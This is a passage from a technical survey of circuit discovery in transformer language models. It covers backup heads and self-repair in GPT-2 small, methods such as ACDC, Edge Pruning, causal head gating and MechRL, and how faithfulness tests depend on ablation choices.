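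where $q_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives to token $i$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under these probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore the variance of the logit changes, weighted towards likely tokens. For example, if "Mary" and "John" each have a probability of 0.5 and ablating a head moves only the logit of "Mary", by 1, the variance is 0.25. If the same head's effect in the intact model was 0.01, its growth is 0.24.

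The method doesn't require the right answer, and it takes 284 runs per prompt. The change in a head's effect on the logits between steps 2 and 4 equals the sum of all interaction terms between the head and members of the primary set, so the method measures their total without testing every subset.

The subtraction matters because a head with a large effect in step 4 may already have had a large effect before the damage. For example, an induction head that is equally important with and without the name movers has zero growth.

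#### Why intact-model scores can miss a backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some backups are invisible to ordinary importance scores. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, and let $b$ be 1 when a backup head is working and 0 when it is ablated. Suppose the logit difference is

$$Y = 3\,[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,]$$

In the intact model $q = 1$, so $Y = 3$ whatever the value of $b$. Ablating the backup therefore has no effect on $Y$, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. A second head with the same activation but no connection to the output would also have zero ablation effect and zero gradient. Any score that depends only on a head's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect would therefore give the two heads the same value.

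Removing the primary set gives $q = 0$ and $Y = 3b$. Ablating the backup now lowers the logit difference by 3, while ablating the irrelevant head still leaves it unchanged.

The proof applies only to that class of scores and to backups that are completely dormant. Other measurements on the intact model may still reveal a backup, for example if it attends to the same words as the heads it can replace.

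#### Recovering the documented backups

The main test measured how well different scores rank the eight documented backups above the other 133 candidate heads. The metric is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other 133. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Score | Model state | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | intact | 0.603 |
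| AtP\* with GradDrop | intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect | name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth in AtP\* score | both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both | 0.941 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers | intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the indirect object | intact | 0.96 |

The improvement clearly comes from comparing the two states, since applying the same comparison to a gradient score works almost as well. The last two rows show that backups are only partly hidden in the intact model. Importance scores miss them, but an analyst who knows which resemblance to the name movers to look for can find them easily. Unlike conditional co-ablation, the attention test relies on knowing that name movers attend to the indirect object.

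The ranking is also less accurate near the top than a reader might expect from an AUC of 0.941. Only four of the eight documented backups are among the top eight heads, and about six are in the top 20. Some of the shortfall may be due to the list of backups itself, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight barely change their effect when the name movers are corrupted.

The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by ablating the name movers. The 2026 study therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list of five heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

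Another control tested whether any comparable damage would reveal the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the study kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC averaged 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. It doesn't depend on normalisation, since holding the normalisation statistics fixed preserved about 80% of the backups' growth and raised the AUC to 0.983.

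To test whether the selected heads carry out repair, the experiment ablated the name movers and fixed the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. Fixing heads selected by correlated activity caused a larger fall, 1.97, so the size of the fall doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

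#### Adding the backups to the circuit

If a circuit is complete, removing the name movers should affect it as much as it affects the full model. Let $r$ be the fall in logit difference when the name movers are ablated. The study defines the incompleteness of a circuit $C$ as

$$D(C) = |\,r(\text{full model}) - r(C)\,|$$

This checks only one removal, whereas Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion covers every subset of the circuit. The table also shows how closely the effect of ablating each choice of eight heads matches that of ablating the documented backups. To measure this, the study ablated the name movers with the chosen eight, then ablated the name movers with the documented backups, and compared the two logit differences on each prompt.

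| Circuit | Incompleteness | Average distance from documented knockout |
|---|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 | |
| With eight random heads | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Published circuit | 0.30 | 0 |
| With top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| With top eight by effect after removal | 0.18 | 1.71 |

Conditional co-ablation halved the incompleteness. The simpler ranking by effect after the name movers are removed reduced it further, but only one of the documented backups is in its top eight, and removing its heads imitates the removal of the documented backups less closely than removing random heads does. A low incompleteness score doesn't prove that the added heads are the missing backups, because other heads with large effects can produce a similar total. Even the distance of 0.99 is not very close, given that the intact logit difference is 2.57 and random heads score 1.24. Conditional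 co-ablation has a clearer advantage over random heads on the full output distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

#### Results beyond the name movers

The evidence is weaker for other groups of heads. The study removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads or duplicate-token heads, using three prompt forms for each group. It then measured each remaining head's repair by holding that head at its intact output. The rank correlation between growth and measured repair was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. Growth is therefore a poor guide to how much repair most heads perform, though ranking heads by growth may still help identify a few strong backups.

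In eight other models, the study ablated the four main induction heads and then ten more heads chosen by each method. Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating random heads in every model. Averaged over model families, however, ablating those chosen by AtP\*, which uses no conditioning, did slightly more damage (6.86 times the random level, against 6.70). These models have no documented backups, and damage alone doesn't show whether a head is a backup or was important all along.

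The analyst also has to supply the primary set. For the name movers, using only one of the three heads still gave an AUC of 0.94. Including wrong heads did more harm than omitting right ones, since adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered the AUC to 0.74. On a new task, the analyst must first find the primary heads by other means, and self-repair may already have made those heads look unimportant.

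### Does a dormant backup belong in the explanation?

An explanation of how the intact model answers a set of prompts can reasonably leave out a head that does nothing on those prompts unless another head is missing. The states that reveal such a head may also never occur in normal use. Rushing and Nanda warn that models are not trained to respond sensibly to ablation, so some apparent self-repair may be an accident of the intervention. The normalisation effect is a proven example, and it would be odd to count a smaller divisor as part of how the model identifies indirect objects.

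Backup heads arguably belong in the circuit because a claim about a circuit usually implies what would happen under intervention. GPT-2 small keeps about nine tenths of its logit difference without the three name movers, so saying that those heads produce the answer would lead readers to expect the wrong result from removing them. The omission matters most to someone who wants to remove a behaviour from a model or confirm that an edit has removed it. Backups may also do the same job on other text, in which case a circuit that omits them will generalise badly.

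McGrath and colleagues leave open whether responsibility lies with the component that acts in the intact model or with those that would compensate for it. They suggest that formal theories of actual causation, which deal with similar cases where a cause has a backup, might help.

Whether a backup head belongs in a circuit seems to depend on what the circuit is meant to explain. A fully dormant head should stay out of the main circuit if the aim is to explain the computation on ordinary prompts, but it has to be included to support a claim about what the model needs or what it could still do after an edit. A published circuit can serve both purposes if it lists backups separately and names the heads whose removal activates them.

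Few real heads are as clear-cut as the one in the proof. Before any damage, the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference, and the negative name movers are fully active. Both groups belong in the circuit on either view, and only the growth in their contribution depends on damage.

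## Selecting a set of components from the scores

Once every component or edge has an importance score, the analyst must choose which to keep. The simplest methods score everything once and keep whatever ranks above a cutoff. Some methods measure importance again after each removal, while others skip the scores and train the selection directly. When some components can compensate for the removal of others, these approaches can return different circuits for the same model and prompts.

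### Cutting a ranking

Top-k selection keeps the k components or edges with the highest absolute scores and ablates the rest. Thresholding keeps everything whose absolute score exceeds a fixed value. Top-k makes it easy to compare circuits of equal size, while a threshold lets the size vary with the task. A suitable threshold also depends on the output measure, since a score of 0.1 means something different for a logit difference than for a KL divergence. The analyst can raise k or lower the threshold until the circuit reproduces enough of the model's behaviour.

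Under either rule, the selected edges may not form a connected graph. A high-scoring edge has no effect if no chain of selected edges links it to the logits. It also has no effect if the component that sends it has no selected inputs, because that component then receives only corrupted inputs and produces the same output as on the corrupted prompt.

Greedy construction avoids part of this problem by building the circuit backwards from the logits:

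1. Start with a circuit that contains only the logits.
2. List every edge that runs into a component already in the circuit.
3. Add the edge with the highest absolute score, along with the component that sends it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the circuit reaches the chosen size.

Every selected edge now leads to the logits. Some components may still have no route from the embedding, and the analyst can delete those at the end. However, the search can't add a strong edge early in the model until it has added a chain of later edges from there to the logits, and one weak edge in that chain can keep the strong edge out.

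### ACDC: pruning backwards from the output

Rankings use scores that the analyst measured with everything else in place. ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery, instead tests each edge in the graph that remains after earlier removals. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the algorithm as follows:

1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the current circuit $H$, and order the components from the logits back to the embedding.
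2. Take the next component $v$ and go through the edges that run into it. For each edge from $w$ to $v$, temporarily replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. Remove the edge for good if this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a threshold $\tau$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}\big) - D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

4. Continue until every component has had its turn.

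ACDC drops any component that loses its last connection to the logits (*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, 2024). ACDC then doesn't have to test that component's inputs, which is probably why Khadka needed only 3,400 to 20,000 forward passes per behaviour in a graph with about 32,000 edges.

The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but the increases can still add up to a large total. With $\tau = 0.001$, a thousand removals that each add 0.0009 would all pass and together raise the divergence by 0.9. By comparison, a circuit that picks one of two names at random has a divergence of 0.69 from a model that is certain of the answer. Analysts therefore run ACDC with several thresholds and check the finished circuits.

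On the greater-than task, ACDC selected 68 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On the indirect object task, one run returned only heads from the published circuit. But ACDC found the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, and not at all when Conmy and colleagues used logit difference instead of KL divergence.

Running ACDC to match the full model's logit difference proved unstable. During one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the full model. Whenever the circuit's difference was too high, removing a helpful component brought it closer to the target, so ACDC discarded components it would otherwise have kept.

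The order in which ACDC tests edges also affects the circuit it finds. By default, it tests edges from later layers first and, within a layer, from higher-numbered heads first. On an induction task, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by testing the heads of each layer in ascending order. Head numbers have no meaning, so this part of the result is arbitrary.

### Learned masks

A mask method gives every component or edge a number between 0 (ablated) and 1 (intact) and adjusts all these numbers together by gradient descent. The model's own weights stay fixed. Subnetwork probing, which Conmy and colleagues adapted from work by Cao, Sanh and Rush, puts the masks on components:

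1. Replace each component's output $z_c$ with the blend $m_c z_c + (1 - m_c) z'_c$, where $z'_c$ is its output on the corrupted prompt.
2. Run a batch of prompts and compute the objective below.
3. Adjust the masks to lower the objective, and repeat.
4. Round every mask to 0 or 1, and keep the edges that join two surviving components.

The objective combines the divergence from the full model with a penalty on size:

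$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_m)\big] + \lambda \sum_c P(m_c \neq 0)$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_m$ are the output distributions of the full and the masked model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping one more component. The penalty uses a probability because the method draws each mask at random from a distribution and learns the distribution's parameters. A plain count of nonzero masks would have no useful gradient.

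Edge Pruning applies the same idea to edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replace the fixed price with a target for the share of edges to remove:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

where $s$ is the current share of removed edges and $t$ is the target, which rises gradually from 0 during training. The method raises $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ while $s$ lags behind $t$, so the pressure grows until the edges go. Runs usually settle slightly below the target, and for very small circuits Bhaskar and colleagues set $t$ above 1, a value that $s$ can never reach.

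Edge masks alone often failed to produce small circuits. Adding a mask for each component, which multiplies the masks on all its outgoing edges, let the method remove many edges at once. Edge masks also need more memory, because each component receives a different combination of earlier outputs and the program must store those outputs separately.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) searches for the rounding threshold that gives the desired number of edges, but notes that rounding does not guarantee a connected path from input to output.

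Uniform gradient sampling, by Li and Janson, changes how the masks vary during training. Each edge has an estimated probability $\theta$ of belonging to the circuit. With $w = \theta(1-\theta)$, the method draws the edge's mask $\alpha$ for each prompt as follows:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} \text{uniform on } (0,1) & \text{with probability } w \\ 1 & \text{with probability } \theta - w/2 \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1 - \theta - w/2 \end{cases}$$

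For $\theta = 0.5$, the three probabilities are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. For $\theta = 0.9$, they are 9%, 85.5% and 5.5%. The method updates $\theta$ only from the prompts on which $\alpha$ fell strictly between 0 and 1, so most of its measurements are of edges whose inclusion is uncertain. Averaged over a uniform $\alpha$, the gradient equals the loss with the edge fully on minus the loss with it fully off. Each update therefore estimates the exact effect of including the edge while most other edges are fully on or off.

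On the indirect object task, this produced a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about twice as many edges. Mask methods can also learn the constants for optimal ablation during the same training run, which ACDC can't do because it would have to find new constants for every circuit it tests.

The choice of loss also affects which components are selected. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains masks to minimize task error plus the number of kept nodes, and finds much smaller circuits than a gradient ranking does. Li and Janson prefer to minimize divergence from the full model, so that leaving out components that work against the right answer does not lower the loss.

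### Three methods, three circuits

An invented model shows why the methods disagree. Components A, B, C and D, in order of layer, all write directly to the output. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be 1 for an intact component and 0 for an ablated one, and let the output measure be

$$Y = \max(5a,\, 6b) + 3c + 2d$$

A and B are a redundant pair, and B does the job slightly better. The full model scores 11.

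Ablating each component alone lowers performance by 0 for A, 1 for B, 3 for C and 2 for D, so top-k selection with k = 2 picks C and D.

Suppose the analyst uses backward pruning, starting from the last layer and removing a component if that lowers $Y$ by less than 2.5. Removing D lowers $Y$ by 2, so the analyst removes it. Removing C would lower $Y$ by 3, so C stays. Removing B lowers $Y$ by only 1, because A compensates for it, so the analyst removes B. With B gone, removing A would lower $Y$ by 5, so A stays.

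**Learned mask.** Suppose the penalty for keeping each component is 2.5, and all masks start at 1. Lowering A's mask reduces the penalty without changing $Y$, so A's mask falls to 0. D's mask also falls, because D contributes 2, which is less than the penalty. B and C each contribute more than the penalty, so their masks stay at 1.

| Method | Circuit | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Top two by single ablation | C, D | 5 |
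| Backward pruning | A, C | 8 |
| Learned mask | B, C | 9 |

The ranking misses both A and B, as noising scores do with any OR gate. Pruning and masks both show that the model needs one of the two, because they measure each in circuits where the other is partly or wholly removed. But neither method favors keeping both. Adding A to the mask's circuit would leave the output at 9 and raise the penalty by 2.5.

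Details of the search determine whether it keeps A or B. If backward pruning tested A before B, it would return B and C. If the masks started at 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, A would contribute 4.5 and B 3.6, so B's mask would fall to 0 instead and the optimisation would stop at a slightly worse circuit.

Conmy and colleagues saw the same pattern in a toy transformer, using subnetwork probing as the mask method. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising to recover redundant edges, but Edge Pruning still kept far fewer of these than of edges whose effects add. ACDC, which doesn't favour edges with large effects, kept about equal numbers of both. In the invented model, denoising scores alone would be enough to identify the pair. The scores are 5, 6, 3 and 2, so the top three components are B, A and C.

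### Causal head gating

A single mask leaves it unclear why a head is on. The head may be necessary, or it may be harmless and the penalty too weak to remove it. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, address this by training two sets of masks, which they call gates, with opposite penalties. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between 0 and 1, so a closed gate amounts to zero ablation. The loss is

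$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; g) - \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(g_h)$$

where $y$ is the correct continuation of prompt $x$, $g_h$ is the gate of head $h$, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped so that the penalty stays weak. Training has two stages:

1. Train the gates with $\lambda = 0$.
2. From this common starting point, train once with $\lambda > 0$, which pushes gates open, and once with $\lambda < 0$, which pushes them closed. The results are $g^+$ and $g^-$.

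A head that matters to the task resists one of the two pushes, while an irrelevant head follows both.

| Role | $g^+$ | $g^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $g^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - g^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $g^+ (1 - g^-)$ |

For example, a head with $g^+ = 0.95$ and $g^- = 0.10$ has an irrelevance score of 0.855.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. To check the labels, they kept the $g^+$ gates in place, went through the heads in order of each score, and compared the correct answer's log-probability with each head on and off. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log-probability, switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it until no such heads were left. This confirms that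 the gates do what the labels imply, but it is weaker evidence about the intact model because the test used the same gated model that produced the scores.

The labels also vary between training runs. Over ten random seeds, 84% of heads scored 0.5 or more as facilitating or interfering in at least one run. Only 0.7% to 1.5% of heads were facilitating on syntax in every run, compared with 18% to 38% on mathematics. Redundancy would produce this pattern. If two heads are interchangeable, the closing penalty shuts one gate and leaves the other open, so one head is labelled "irrelevant" and the other "facilitating", and a new seed can swap the labels. Nam and colleagues likewise conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, and they recommend doing several runs.

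A contrastive version trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one kind of prompt and destroy it on another. In one test, the gates were trained to preserve the ability to infer a task from examples and destroy the ability to follow a written instruction. On forming plurals, a task outside the training set, they reduced accuracy from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. Gates trained to do the reverse worked less well, because accuracy with instructions fell to 21% when they were supposed to preserve it.

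### MechRL: learning how to prune

All these methods start again for each new behaviour. In MechRL, Khadka uses reinforcement learning to train one pruning policy on many behaviours in GPT-2 small and then applies it to others. The search begins with the 3,000 edges that score highest by integrated gradients. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

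$$\Phi = w\Big(1 - \frac{k}{K}\Big) - \lambda \max(0,\, f^{*} - f)$$

where $k$ of the $K = 3{,}000$ edges remain, $f$ is the circuit's faithfulness and $f^*$ is a target slightly below the faithfulness of all 3,000 edges together. Faithfulness here is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence divided by the divergence with every edge cut. The policy thus earns reward for removing edges as long as faithfulness stays above the target.

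Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours (four variants each of the indirect object, greater-than and docstring tasks) and tested it on seven others. The policy found usable circuits for the new behaviours without further training, and 80 more training iterations on each behaviour improved the circuits. For a simple syllogism, the circuit shrank from 1,175 edges to 290 while its faithfulness rose from 0.83 to 0.92. Policies trained from random weights still found larger circuits after 200 iterations, typically 1.65 times as large.

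Between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept ranked too low by gradient score to be included in a top-k circuit of the same size. Deleting these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours.

It still does worse than existing methods on circuit size or compute. The table gives the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets, for five of the ten behaviours. The greedy search used logit-difference scores.

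| Behaviour | ACDC | Greedy search on EAP-IG scores | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Docstring | 502 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.90) | 725 (0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 (0.94) | 2,000 (0.91) | 700 (0.93) |
| Country and capital | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9 on nine of the ten behaviours. On the tenth, capitals, no threshold gave more than 0.72. MechRL fell just short of 0.9 on two behaviours. Its higher faithfulness explains some of the difference in circuit size, but probably not a factor of five.

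MechRL needs about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC. Training the policy took about 600,000 passes, so MechRL would use fewer in total only after roughly 100 behaviours. With the extra training, which takes another 40,000 passes per behaviour, it would always use more than ACDC. The policy also can't recover an edge that the first selection left out. Khadka excluded induction because a faithful circuit for it required a starting set of about 16,000 edges, too many for the policy to handle. MechRL shows that a pruning procedure can transfer between behaviours, but for now there is little practical reason to use MechRL.

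### Choosing by model size, budget and purpose

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three methods on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, using one H100 GPU. All circuits left out about 96.6% of the edges.

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k on EAP scores | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |
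| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | not run | |

Edge Pruning's running time hardly grows with the number of prompts because it takes a fixed number of training steps and repeats fewer prompts when the set is larger. It therefore suits tasks with varied wording, where a few hundred prompts may not be representative.

For a small model and one narrow task, ACDC takes a manageable amount of compute, and its record of removals is easy to inspect. A gradient ranking is best for a quick first look or for preselecting a generous set of components. The small circuits it selects can perform very poorly in larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, in models with more than 160 million parameters, circuits from EAP-IG recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

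ACDC becomes impractical for models with billions of parameters. CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million edges, and testing them one by one would take millions of runs. Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluates logical expressions in this model. The circuit's accuracy was 79%, compared with 82% for the full model. Each search used 32 H100 GPUs for about 35 hours, and Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small part of the result.

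*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reduces the work of Edge Pruning by first discarding edges with low EAP scores. This first step has to be conservative, because S-inhibition heads can have low scores and still be necessary in combination with other heads.

Causal head gating takes much less compute, since it trains one number per head and runs in minutes even on models with billions of parameters. It also needs no corrupted prompts, so it can handle long mathematical solutions. But it covers only attention heads and doesn't show how they connect.

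None of these methods reliably finds both components of a redundant pair. When both are needed, as they are for removing a behaviour, the analyst can search in both the noising and denoising directions, or ablate the first circuit and search again.

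## Testing whether the circuit reproduces the model

To test a circuit, analysts keep its components or edges intact, ablate everything else, and compare the output with the full model's on the same prompts. The closer the two outputs are, the more faithful the circuit is. Analysts run and score this comparison in different ways, and a circuit can do well under one method and badly under another.

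### Two ways to state faithfulness

Let $Y(M)$ be the full model's average output measure, usually a logit difference, and $Y(C)$ the same average when only the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues used the absolute difference:

$$|\,Y(M) - Y(C)\,|$$

A perfect score is 0. Most later studies use a ratio, which also requires $Y(\varnothing)$, the output with every component ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{Y(C) - Y(\varnothing)}{Y(M) - Y(\varnothing)}$$

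Mueller and colleagues chose the ratio for their benchmark because a circuit always scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. The table compares the two forms for a model with $Y(M) = 3.5$ and $Y(\varnothing) = -0.5$.

| Circuit's logit difference | Absolute difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
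| −1.5 | 5.0 | −0.25 |

The absolute difference gives the same score to a circuit that falls short of the model's logit difference by 1 and one that exceeds it by 1, while the ratio distinguishes them. The ratio also allows comparisons between tasks, since a gap of 1 is small if the model's logit difference is 10 and large if it is 1.5. But the ratio is unstable when ablating everything hardly changes the output, because the denominator is then close to zero.

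Some studies report a simpler percentage, $Y(C)/Y(M)$, which leaves out the ablated model. The published figure of 87% for the indirect object circuit was calculated this way. The circuit's logit difference is about 3.1, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56.

A ratio above 1 usually means that the circuit lacks components that work against the answer. In the earlier example, four heads contribute 2, 2, 1 and −2 to a logit difference of 3. A circuit with only the three positive heads gives 5, so its faithfulness is 1.67 if the fully ablated model gives 0. A circuit with only the negative head gives −2, so its faithfulness is −0.67. Scores below 0 mean that the circuit favours the wrong answer more than the ablated model does.

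In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied how Pythia-70m continues sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill". A comma fits if the politician signed the bill, and "was" fits if "the bill" begins a new clause. Their circuit, made of 65 sparse-autoencoder features instead of heads and MLP blocks, had an extreme faithfulness score of 3.48. A circuit of 155 features for a similar ambiguity, "The guitarist knew the song", scored only 0.20.

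Hanna and Mueller think the circuit that scored 3.48 lacks many features that favour the comma. When they lowered the threshold for including features, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1, but it came close only with many hundreds of features, too many to label by hand. They therefore treated the two circuits as collections of influential features and did not claim to have found the whole mechanism. Their formula also averages the ratios for individual sentences, so a few sentences with small denominators could have inflated the score.

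### Six choices in an ablation test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) identify six choices that define an ablation test. The right-hand column shows the choices Wang and colleagues made when they tested the indirect object circuit.

| Choice | Options | Indirect object test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons, features | heads |
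| Part to ablate | nodes, edges, paths from input to output | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean, activation from another prompt | mean |
| Token positions | all, or specific ones | specific |
| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one | corrupt a clean run |
| Set | the circuit, or everything outside it | everything outside |

Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies, and no two made the same six choices.

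The last two choices combine into four tests. Corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run should preserve the behaviour, and restoring the circuit in a corrupted run should bring it back. Analysts use both to measure faithfulness, but the two tests are not equivalent. Activations saved from a clean run already reflect what the circuit's heads received from components outside the circuit, so restoring them lets in information through edges the circuit doesn't contain. Corrupting every edge outside the circuit prevents this. In the other two tests, corrupting the circuit in a clean run should destroy the behaviour, and restoring everything except the circuit in a corrupted run should not bring it back.

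### How far the 87% moves

Miller and colleagues repeated the indirect object test with different choices:

| Change | Effect on the percentage |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | much higher |
| Use activations from single prompts instead of means | lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | lower |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | higher than with the indirect object first |
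| Average over more prompts to get the replacement value | higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage | much higher |

The first change matters most for the published claim. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads joined by particular edges but tested it by ablating heads, so any head in the circuit could still directly affect any later one, even if the circuit had no edge between them. Ablating edges at the specified token positions matches the description more closely, and the median score in that test was well over 100%. The edges missing from the description therefore probably lower the logit difference when the model runs without ablation.

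The last change concerns only the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[Y_M(x)]} \quad\text{rather than}\quad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{Y_C(x)}{Y_M(x)}\right]$$

Here $Y_C(x)$ and $Y_M(x)$ are the logit differences of the circuit and the full model on prompt $x$. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The ratios for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Both methods are valid, but the average of ratios gives a lot of weight to prompts on which the full model barely distinguishes the names.

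Scores also varied widely between prompts under every version of the test. For some groups of prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Small denominators can explain the outliers. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit recovers 10,000%, though it is off by only 0.99. Small denominators are less likely to explain the spread in the middle half, since the model clearly prefers the right name on most prompts. The circuit therefore matches the model on average, but its logit difference is too large or too small on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting worst-case performance as well as the average.

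Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One, from a four-layer model without MLP blocks, predicts argument names in Python documentation. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, this circuit did much better with mean activations than with activations from other prompts. Restricting it to its stated token positions lowered its score, which suggests that its components also matter at other positions. The same restriction raised the score of the indirect-object circuit.

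The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% when activations outside the circuit were replaced with those from prompts about athletes in other sports, and far higher when they were replaced with means. The two replacements have different baselines, because ablating the whole model with means leaves it guessing, with about 33% accuracy, while activations from another athlete's prompt push it towards a particular wrong sport. The researchers who found this circuit wanted to locate where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit, so Miller and colleagues don't count the result against them.

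### The ablation partly defines the task

These results don't show whether only one version of the test is correct. To find out, Miller and colleagues used models built with Tracr, the compiler mentioned earlier, because the program each model implements is known.

One such model reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". An edge runs from the input to the attention head in the second layer, and the head uses this edge only for each token's position. Setting the edge to zero destroys that information and breaks the model. Replacing it with the activation from another string does no harm, because the positions are the same in every string. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement from another prompt.

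Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic search methods on this model, using the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer. The methods could not fully recover that circuit because they replaced activations with those from other prompts, or approximated doing so, instead of setting them to zero. Two of them also scored nodes, although the target was a set of edges. Miller and colleagues changed the target circuit to match the ablation the methods used, and adapted the two node-scoring methods to score edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, on this model and on another that reverses a list.

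Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine a best circuit, because the ablation also specifies part of the task. On the indirect object task, zero ablation also tests the mechanism that decides a name should come next. Mean ablation over prompts with the same template leaves that mechanism's output mostly in place, so it tests only the choice of name. A mean over ordinary web text would probably behave more like zero ablation.

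Some choices in testing a circuit have a right answer. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should ablate edges if the circuit is made of edges, and should ablate at specific token positions if the circuit specifies them. For the other choices, they ask researchers to describe the procedure exactly and to decide which task they expect the circuit to perform.

Practice has partly changed. Mueller and colleagues cite this work to explain why their benchmark fixes one corrupted prompt for each test prompt, and they add that the output measure also defines the task. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the pull that an earlier number exerts on a later estimate. Because no standard measure of anchoring existed, the study proposed one and checked that it tracked the model's behaviour before using it to find a circuit. But there is still no common procedure,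 and Li and Subramani's 2026 zero-ablation tests would give different numbers from the benchmark's.

### Scoring a method across circuit sizes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits, not individual circuits. Its circuit track covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and tasks on indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks the edges or nodes, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits containing the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of them. Researchers can use a public test set during development, but the leaderboard uses a private one.

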